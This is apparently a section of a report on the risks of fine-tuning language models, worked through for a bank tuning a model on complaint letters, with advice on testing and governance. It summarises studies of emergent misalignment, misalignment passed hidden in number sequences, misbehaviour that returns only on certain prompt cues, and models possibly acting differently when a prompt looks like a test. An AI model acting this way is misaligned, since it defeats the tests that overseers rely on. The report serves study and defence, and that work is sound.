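Attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open-weight models trained on insecure code, only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, but this is less surprising because the test questions also concern safety and harm.

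Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions about the subject of the training data. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Model averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relation to model size. Versions trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near 0, so the bad answers in the datasets were responsible for the misbehaviour.

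The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but they may not be sturdier. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapter had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. At the other extreme, Ministral lost almost 7 points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. The team also ran each combination only once.

The results show that a single score can be misleading. Averaged over the eight models, tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, yet the discrimination score rose by 0.18. Tuning on wrong financial advice produced misaligned answers to 18% of those questions. Two other datasets, which taught flattery and false statements, produced fewer misaligned answers to the eight questions but had more than twice the overall effect.

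It is also unclear how much of this carries over to human-written text, because most of the training sets came from language models. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

Stopping training early sometimes prevents misalignment. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped with at least 90% of the coding skill learned and no measurable misalignment. This never worked with medical advice, because the misbehaviour appeared along with the skill. They could not inspect GPT-4o's intermediate versions, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

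Retraining on good examples can appear to fix a misaligned model completely when it hasn't. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring GPT-4o's misalignment score down to 0.1%, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery was largely an artefact of differences in response length. More seriously, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in good data, or training on it afterwards, removed the misbehaviour from ordinary tests, but it came back when a prompt contained certain cues, some of which were hard to guess in advance.

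### Traits carried in another model's output

Organisations often use one language model to write training examples for another. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such examples can pass on a trait even when their content is unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers, trained a "student" on 10,000 of the rest, and asked it to name its favourite animal. In one set of runs, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

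Transfer works best when teacher and student start from the same base model. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let the student have weights $\Phi_0$ and the teacher $\Phi_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On the number prompts, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, with $\eta$ again the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

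$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \;\geq\; 0$$

So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, $\Delta$ no longer gives the direction from the student to the teacher, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with the same starting weights, the overlap can be too small for the trait to show.

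In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and measured the gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
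| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but when the student trained on text the teacher wrote, the effect was small without one. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

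The effect is also fragile. In the wolf experiment, the share of wolf answers dropped to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt used in the student's training. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and concluded that adapters cause the transfer. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million of them, so adapters can't be the whole explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Yet Tang and colleagues kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia with random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared.

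Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmless preferences, such as a love of wolves. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that these experiments can't show whether the student picks up the liking or only the concept of the animal. But Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment in this way. They trained a student on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and the student still gave misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues ran a similar experiment but kept such numbers in, so some of the meaning was visible in the data. They told GPT-4o to be evil, had it produce 14,927 number sequences, and trained another copy of GPT-4o on them. The copy gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question resembled the training format. Checking for one suspected trait may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer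 in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait sometimes transfers more strongly than the teacher's own.

### Personal data in the weights

Suppose one of our bank's replies quotes an eight-digit account number that the customer's letter did not contain. Before fine-tuning, the model gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, and the whole number about one in 100 million. Those digits add about 18.4 to the loss. If training raises each probability to 0.9, they add only 0.84, and the model produces the full number 43% of the time when given the same letter and the start of the same reply. General skill at writing letters can't predict these digits, so the loss on them can fall only if the weights store them.

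If the number appears in the customer's letter, the model can learn to copy it instead of memorizing it, a useful skill that works for any customer. The details most at risk of being memorized are therefore those that staff looked up and added. Several passes through the data increase the risk, because each one makes the model more likely to produce the same digits.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leak in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text, picked out 1,800 passages that seemed likely to match its training data, and confirmed that 604 did. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. The one-in-three success rate doesn't show how much a tuned complaints model would reveal, because it applies only to these selected passages and to pretraining data in an old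 model.

Staff can easily delete a record from a RAG store by removing the document and its entry in the search index. The next search can't return it unless a copy survives elsewhere. The software can also check whether an employee may see a document before passing it to the model. Neither control is possible with a model's weights, because they contain no separate entry for a customer that staff could delete or hide from certain users.

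The training procedure explains why. After $T$ steps the weights are

$$\Phi_T = \Phi_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(\Phi_{t-1})$$

where $g_t(\Phi_{t-1})$ is the list of slopes for batch $t$, calculated at the weights that the previous step left behind. If a customer's file was in batch 10, it changed the weights after step 10, and with them every slope from step 11 onwards. Subtracting the file's own contribution to batch 10 would leave all those later effects in place.

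The only sure remedy is to retrain from the saved base model without the file. This is affordable for an adapter, but the new model needs new tests. Quicker "unlearning" methods train the existing model to stop producing the unwanted text, which may suppress it without erasing it. They can also have side effects. Gulati and Raval cite work in which removing one narrow concept caused misbehaviour in unrelated areas.

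### Skills that a misuser could use

Most organisations fine-tune a model to make it better at something, and Williams and colleagues point out that a legitimate improvement can also make the model more useful for causing harm. A model that learns to find security flaws so that engineers can fix them will find the same flaws for an attacker. This can happen even if the model still refuses everything it refused before, because an attacker can word the request exactly as an engineer would.

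The gains can be large relative to their cost. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues that Williams and colleagues cite, estimated how much extra training computing would have been needed for the same improvement in test scores. For most of the techniques it covered, this was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than 20 times. These figures cover better prompting and access to tools as well as fine-tuning, and higher test scores are only loosely related to harm.

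The risk of misuse depends on how much the tuned model adds to what the misuser already had, including the base model and anything else available online. How much it adds depends heavily on the field. Williams and colleagues expect the risk to be greater when the base model is already very capable or its weights are public.

### The bank's complaint files

Emergent misalignment is unlikely at the bank, because people wrote the replies and most of them are presumably correct. In the health experiment, mild misalignment resulted when a quarter of the answers were wrong, which would be 5,000 of the bank's 20,000 files. That is not a safe limit, since Wang and colleagues saw their "toxic" feature grow more active with only 5% bad data, before any test showed misbehaviour. The files to look for are those in which the bank misled someone, for instance by telling a customer that she had no right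 to a refund when she did. As with the insecure code, someone asked for help and got something harmful without being told. Even if training on these files left the model's wider behaviour unchanged, it would teach the model to turn down valid claims.

Traits from another model are not a concern while people write every reply in the tuning data. They could become one if the bank has a language model remove names from the files to protect customers' privacy. If the bank had already tuned that model from the same base model as the new one, the conditions for transferring traits would be close to ideal. An untuned copy of the base model would be safer, since it has no traits that the new model lacks.

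Memorisation is the most serious of these risks for the bank. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data used in fine-tuning, and the files contain a great deal of it. The bank could replace names and account details with placeholders before training and have ordinary software fill in the real ones afterwards. This would protect account numbers, but a customer's description of her divorce might still identify her without giving her name.

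The model gains the ability to write letters that sound like the bank's. A fraudster with access to it could request a polite letter that offers a refund and asks the customer to confirm their details, and nothing in that request would look harmful. But the fraudster could get most of the same benefit by giving a public chatbot one genuine letter to imitate.

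## Testing whether a fine-tuned model has changed

The bank's base model came with test results from its developer, and the bank would rather use those than pay for new ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, under which providers of the most advanced models don't have to repeat earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate". A review of where the pretraining data came from is still appropriate after fine-tuning, but a refusal rate may not be, because it was measured before the weights changed.

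### When the base model's results carry over

Some changes to a model don't affect its behaviour, so the old test results still hold. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, list storing the model in a different file format, running it on different chips, and reorganising the calculations in a way that gives identical results. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, so the old results are at best a prediction of how the fine-tuned model will behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method for proving in advance that a limited amount of fine-tuning will change behaviour only to a limited extent, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

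The bank can't predict whether fine-tuning will make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that UltraMedical was safer than its counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The bank can't rely on good task scores either. In another case, reported in *SafeTune* (2026), a small Llama model tuned on 8,000 conversations between doctors and patients kept its score on medical exam questions, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

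The old results are still useful as a baseline, but the bank should rerun the base model's tests itself. A published score usually comes from different prompts, settings and grading, any of which could explain why it differs from the fine-tuned model's score.

### The Joint Research Centre study

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the study by Pacchiardi and colleagues in October 2025. It addresses the question of when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one under the EU AI Act. The Commission's guidelines use a threshold for training compute, whereas the study proposes measuring behaviour. Outside experts wrote the study, and it does not state the Commission's position. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) still lists the question as unsettled.

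Pacchiardi and colleagues' preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers give each model questions of graded difficulty and estimate its level in four broad cognitive domains. If $C_o$ is the list of levels for the original model and $C_a$ the list for the altered one, the distance between them is

$$d_1(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

where $n$ is the number of capabilities. An alternative, $d_\infty$, takes only the largest single difference. Suppose one round of tuning lowers reading ability by 0.4 and a later round lowers numerical ability by 0.4. Then $d_1$ is 0.8 but $d_\infty$ is still 0.4. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour $d_1$ because it adds up successive changes, provided that they don't cancel each other out. This matters for an organisation that tunes repeatedly in small steps, as long as it measures each version against the original and not just against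 the previous one.

The other direct method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement):

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ the options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. So $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models would agree. The agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy is

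$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The study contains no worked results, so this example is made up. Two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, and they choose the same option on 90. If we treat each choice as certain, $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.90$ and $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 \approx 0.653$, which gives $\kappa_p \approx 0.71$. The models have the same accuracy even though they answer 10 questions differently.

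Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and because item-by-item results depend heavily on the questions chosen. A bank that uses a model for one job has good reason to prefer item-by-item results. But CAPA needs multiple-choice questions, and its proposed extension to other formats is untested, so it would not help much with letters.

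Neither method is designed to detect weakened refusals. A capability profile records what a model can do, but refusing is a tendency. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies and the resulting risk can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave profiles of tendencies to future work. The medical model in *SafeTune* might therefore have shown little change on their main measure.

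Because direct testing is laborious, the study also considers proxies: the cost of the modification, the computing used, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights. It sets out how a regulator could check whether they work:

1. Choose the measures that describe one method, such as supervised adapter training.
2. Design experiments that vary those measures systematically.
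3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If the measures predict the movement well enough, set a threshold on them that matches the threshold for profiles.

Pacchiardi and colleagues did not run these experiments. They also set no thresholds, which they regard as a policy choice.

Later evidence suggests that computing and data volume are poor proxies for how much fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B several times on the same 6,000 medical questions with the same training settings, varying only the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked unrelated questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needed. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, and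 compared with training on correct answers alone, the share of acceptable answers was 15 percentage points lower when half the training answers were harmful and 43 points lower when all of them were. Computing and data volume were essentially the same in every run, so neither could have predicted the difference.

### Designing a regression test

A regression test runs the same prompts before and after a change to find out what got worse. The bank's test would need at least five parts.

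| What could get worse | Prompts | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality | Complaint letters held back from training | Factual errors, and the share of drafts staff would send |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, including some about bank fraud | Share answered |
| Needless refusals | Harmless requests that look suspicious | Share refused |
| Bias | The same complaint under different names, ages and nationalities | Differences in tone and in the compensation suggested |
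| Leakage | Training letters, each with the start of the bank's reply | Private details completed correctly |

The tests of refusals and needless refusals belong together, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest, a public test set with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In the leakage test, the base model shows how many details a model can guess or copy from the letter, and anything the tuned model gets right beyond that suggests memorisation. Ordinary software can check the digits.

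Bias needs its own test because it may not show up in accuracy scores. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically tuned version of Qwen3-8B showed more demographic bias than its base model and handled contradictory information worse, but neither problem was apparent from its score on ordinary cases.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing on a fixed set of high-value cases, including past failures, and checking for broken rules rather than changed wording. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later edit. In 81 comparisons across three successive updates to a model, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block release. The bank would also have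 to keep its test set out of the training data, or a later model could pass by memorising the answers.

Test results can be too coarse or too fine to be useful. In an early run of Kaplan's tests, two of the seven kinds of behaviour shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. A single changed answer, on the other hand, may be due to chance. *CASPER* (2026) therefore tracks "slices", groups of related prompts on which a model should do uniformly well or badly. The bank might have one slice for card fraud and another for bereavement.

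Testing more slices produces more false alarms. With 20 independent slices, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by counting every comparison, including those a team might prefer not to report.

A fixed test finds only the problems that somebody thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a more open-ended search, which collects both models' answers to a wide range of prompts, looks for patterns that distinguish one model's answers from the other's, and checks those patterns on new prompts. The bank could run this search once and add whatever it finds to the frozen set.

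### Why safety scores vary

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, to a degree controlled by its temperature setting, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and found unstable refusals in all four. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that one tuned Llama model, when asked to insult Asian students, scolded the user in one test and produced racist remarks in another. Repeated scores also generally varied more for the tuned models than for their base models, so a test that is precise enough for the base model may not be precise enough for the tuned one.

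Training also adds randomness, as Cao and colleagues' repeated runs showed. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, the share of harmful requests answered ranged from 73% to 82% across five runs that differed only in their random seed. This variation matters little if the bank deploys the exact version it tested, but it matters a great deal if the bank approves a training procedure and reruns it every quarter.

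Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, studied that second case with 2,124 training runs, mostly of models that detect false statements in other models' answers. One procedure had an average score of 0.884, comfortably above the required 0.70, but 12 of its 59 runs fell short. To show with confidence $1-\delta$ that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of runs fail, a developer who sees no failures needs

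$$N \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

runs. That means 22 runs if $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 10%, 59 if they are 5%, and 459 if they are 1%. The result doesn't carry over to new data. A procedure that never failed in 59 runs on one task failed in 20 of 29 on a related one. Few organisations will train a large model 59 times, so in practice they will have to test each new version. Public documentation won't fill the gap, since none of the 300 model descriptions that Choi and colleagues surveyed reported how often training fails.

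Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on the test. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Llama-8B on maths problems, it became less harmful than its base model on one set of prompts and more harmful on another. They also tuned Qwen-4B on science questions with one-letter answers, after which it tended to give similarly short, meaningless answers to harmful requests. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% because the automated grader marked many of these answers as unsafe, when the model had actually become less capable of answering.

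Graders also make the opposite mistake and miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers a grader missed. Fine-tuning is often meant to change style. If the bank's model learns to write in polite, official prose, the grader may start missing harmful answers it would have caught before. Its errors may then no longer cancel out, as Kaplan argues they mostly do when the grader makes the same ones before and after tuning. People should therefore check a sample of answers from both models.

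Automated grading is especially hard to use in banking. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though they are better at spotting open violence. Public lists of harmful requests cover weapons and malware, but the bank's most likely harm is a polite letter that wrongly denies a refund. Complaints staff would have to write and grade test cases for such letters themselves.

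Finally, a model's settings can hide a change. With reasoning switched on, Kaplan's model trained on 75% harmful answers scored only 1.2 points below the version trained on correct ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points below it. An organisation that tested with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money would be running the model in a setting it had not tested.

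### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the bank wants to know whether fine-tuning has raised the share of harmful requests answered from 1% to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula. For yes-or-no scores, with a separate set of prompts for each model, it becomes

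$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts per model, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two rates, and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution: 1.960 for the 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. So

$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2 \times (0.0099+0.0291)}{0.02^2} \approx 765$$

Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 requests. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

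Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because some requests are harder to refuse than others and pairing removes that source of variation. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that only the tuned model answers harmfully, and $c$ the share that only the base model does. Then

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,b+c-(b-c)^2\,]}{(b-c)^2}$$

If the tuned model repeats every one of the base model's failures, $c = 0$ and $b = 0.02$, and about 385 prompts are enough. If it repeats half of them, the bank needs about 580. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and the bank again needs 765. The bank won't know the overlap beforehand, so it is sensible to plan for 765 shared prompts.

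These formulas are approximate when harmful answers are this rare. In the best case, 385 prompts would produce only about eight new harmful answers, and an exact test would detect the change about 78% of the time.

The prompts must also be independent. Fifty requests reworded 15 times each make 750 prompts but contain much less information than 750 different requests. Miller found that ignoring such groupings made the margin of error on one reading test look a third of its true size. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the error caused by randomness in the model's answers. In one of his examples, which had 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

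### What a pass can show

"No significant difference" is weak evidence that a model hasn't changed, because a small enough test will almost always produce that result. Suppose that, on separate sets of 765 prompts, the base model gives 8 harmful answers and the tuned model gives 12. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.5. If the bank decided beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to 2 points, the model passes. If its limit was 1 point, the result is inconclusive and the bank needs to test more prompts. Kaplan reports such a range whenever he finds no change, so that readers can see how large a change he might have missed.

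If a model gives no harmful answers to 765 independent prompts, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below 0.4%. With 35 prompts, that upper bound is 8.2%. Both bounds apply only to requests like the ones in the test, so random sampling provides little evidence of how the model holds up against a fraudster who keeps rewording a request until something works.

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Kaplan saw no sign that this affected his results but could not rule it out. An ordinary test would not reveal misbehaviour that appears only after a particular cue, as in the conditional misalignment experiments.

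A pass can still support a useful decision if the bank states the result narrowly enough. The bank could record that this version of the model, with the live system prompt and reasoning switched off, answered at most 1.5 percentage points more of the listed harmful requests than the base model did. That would be a reasonable basis for letting complaints staff use the model's drafts, which they check before sending, but not for letting the model send letters by itself or for approving the next version without testing it.

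## The controls a fine-tuned model needs from approval to retirement

The bank's test results matter only if someone has the authority to act on them. Someone also has to decide whether to fine-tune a model, which files to use, and what to do with it when staff no longer need it. The table shows one way to divide these decisions. A small firm might give several of them to one person, as long as whoever trains the model does not also approve its release.

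| Step | Decision | Who decides | Record | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether prompting or RAG would be enough | Head of complaints | Trial results and a written reason | Tuning a model to fix an out-of-date document |
| Base model | Which model and version | Technology lead | Version, licence, baseline tests | A start the bank can't go back to |
| Data | Which files to use | Data protection officer | List of files, sources and exclusions | Private details or bad replies in the weights |
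| Training run | Which settings to use | Lead engineer | Versions of data and code, settings, hash of the weights | A live model that nobody can trace |
| Release | Whether staff may use it, and for what | Risk committee | Test results, conditions, names | An untested version in daily use |
| Monitoring | Whether it still works | Head of complaints | Staff corrections, graded samples | A slow decline that nobody notices |
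| Rollback | When to withdraw a version | Duty manager | Time, reason, version restored | More bad letters while the committee arranges a meeting |
| Re-tuning | Whether a change needs new approval | Risk committee | Comparison with the approved version | Small changes that add up |
| Deletion | What to erase and what to keep | Data protection officer | List of deleted copies | Forgotten copies of customer data |

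Published guidance covers most of these steps, but it is voluntary. In July 2024, NIST, the US government's standards institute, released its *Generative AI Profile* to supplement its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST is now revising. The Profile lists suggested actions for organisations that build or use generative AI. In January 2026, NIST (2026) said it also planned to issue security controls for adapting generative AI.

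The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. The group's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover 18 domains, from auditing to the management of staff devices. The Alliance counts makers of fine-tuned models as model providers only if they distribute models for others to build on. Our bank tunes a model for its own staff, so it may fall outside this definition, but the guidelines are still a useful checklist for it.

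### Purpose, base model and data

NIST includes fine-tuning and RAG among the things to consider when an organisation defines a system's purpose. The bank should first try prompting and RAG on a few hundred old letters, and fine-tune only if staff still have to reorganise the drafts. It should record this reason for fine-tuning, because once a newer model can organise letters well without tuning, the bank can retire its own version.

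NIST suggests comparing the benchmark scores of candidate base models before choosing one to tune, but those scores are measured before tuning. Cao and colleagues found that the same base model can keep its refusals or lose many of them, depending on the tuning data. It would be safer to tune two or three candidates on a sample of the complaint files and compare the results.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) recommend recording the chosen model's exact version and origin, any restrictions on its use, and the uses the organisation has ruled out. A name such as "Llama 8B" would be too vague, because developers release several versions under similar names.

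The data protection officer first has to decide whether the bank may use the letters at all. Customers wrote them to get a complaint resolved, and few will have expected the bank to train a model on them. NIST recommends checking that any use of sensitive data is lawful and letting people withdraw consent for present or future use. Withdrawal is hard to carry out because deleting a file does not remove its effect on the model's weights. The bank therefore needs a list of which files went into which version of the model, so that it can at least tell a customer whether it trained a model on her letter.

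NIST also recommends verifying where the data came from, checking it for bias and privacy violations, and removing duplicates. At the bank, engineers can replace names and account numbers with placeholders. Complaints staff have to look for replies that misled customers, because an engineer would probably not recognise a wrongly refused refund.

The bank should also set aside its test letters at this stage, dividing the files by customer. If a customer's first letter is in the training data and her second is in the test set, the model may do well on the second because it has memorised details from the first.

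### A record of the training run

Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary bank that fine-tunes a model on customer service transcripts to answer questions about mortgages. Months later, a customer complains that the model recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable. Investigators need to know which version, prompt and settings were in use that day, and who approved that version. At many organisations this information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails.

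As a remedy, they propose an audit trail, a log in date order that covers both technical events and human decisions. During a training run, software would record the versions of the data and code, the settings, the random seed, and a hash of the resulting weights. People would add their approvals, any waivers of normal controls, and attestations, such as a statement that the bank has the right to use its data. Each of these human entries would include a name, a reason and any limits.

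To reveal tampering, the software calculates a hash for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $h_i$ is its hash, and $H$ is the function that produces the hash. If someone changes the date of an approval in entry 40, the stored hash no longer matches the entry. If they also replace the hash, entry 41 no longer matches. A person who controls the whole file could still recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stronger protections, including digital signatures and an outside timestamping service. None of these can reveal an entry that was false when someone first recorded it, or an event that nobody logged.

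The trail also shows the order of events but not their causes. Investigators at the imaginary bank could establish that the bad advice came after a change of prompt, but they would need the models themselves to find out whether the prompt caused it. NIST says that access to the untuned model helps engineers separate the influence of the original weights from that of fine-tuning. The bank should also save the exact adapter it tested, because repeating the fine-tuning with the same settings and seed on different hardware may produce slightly different weights.

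NIST recommends that each inventory entry include the underlying model, its version and how the organisation accesses it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to compare the inventory with training job logs and check that it includes fine-tuned models. This comparison would expose any adapter that an engineer trained but never registered. Auditors should also verify that engineers sign the weights, keep them under version control and validate them before use.

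### Ranking what could go wrong

The bank can't test for everything, so it has to decide which failures deserve the most effort. Hacker and Holweg recommend failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers use to rank the ways a product or process could fail, and apply it to modified models. One of their examples is a chatbot that assesses customers for car insurance and has learned from the company's past decisions to discriminate. The bank's model could also learn to discriminate if staff used to offer some groups of customers less compensation.

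For each possible failure, a team usually assigns three ranks from 1 to 10. Severity is how much harm the failure would do, occurrence is how often it would happen, and detection is how hard it would be to catch in time. Multiplying the ranks gives a risk score:

$$\text{risk score} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

In this invented example, the bank gives a severity of 8 to a letter that wrongly denies a refund. With the untuned model, occurrence is 3 and detection is 7, so the score is 168. Fine-tuning on old replies makes such drafts more common, which raises occurrence to 5 and the score to 280. The bank then introduces better tests, including an automatic check of every draft against its refund rules. Detection falls to 3 and the score to 120.

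The tuned model's lower score, 120 against 168, doesn't show that it is safer than the untuned model was, because ranks show only order. An occurrence rank of 5 means more often than a rank of 3, but not five thirds as often. Suppose that occurrence rank 3 stands for one bad draft in 10,000 and rank 5 for one in 400, and that the bank's checks miss 70% of bad drafts at detection rank 7 and 10% at rank 3. The last column shows how many wrong denials would then reach customers.

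| Stage | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score | Wrong denials per 100,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 | 7 |
| Tuned model | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 | 175 |
| Tuned model, better tests | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 | 25 |

The score has fallen by more than a quarter, yet customers receive over three times as many wrong denials as before tuning. Multiplying the ratings can also hide severity, because a disastrous but rare failure (10 × 2 × 5) scores 100, the same as a trivial one that happens constantly (2 × 10 × 5). FMEA is still a good way to make a team list and argue about possible failures, but the bank should use estimated rates wherever it has them and review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score.

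### The release decision

NIST recommends setting minimum performance thresholds and using them to make a "go" or "no-go" decision. The risk committee should agree on these thresholds before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to choose ones that the model already meets.

At least five actions in NIST's Profile call for a new assessment after fine-tuning. One is to verify that fine-tuning has not weakened safety and security controls. Another is to re-evaluate a tuned model's safety features when its risk exceeds what the organisation will tolerate. This is circular, because the bank needs the evaluation to find out how large the risk is.

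NIST also lets each organisation decide how much testing is enough. A bank could try a few dozen harmful prompts, see no harmful answers and reasonably say it had followed the advice, even though such a small test could miss a serious problem.

The Cloud Security Alliance is more specific about evidence. Its auditors take a sample of models and look for evidence that each was tested against deliberate attacks and assessed for privacy and bias before release. They also look for a description of what changed since the previous version and documented approval by someone authorized to give it. These checks show whether the bank did the work, but they don't set a standard for the results.

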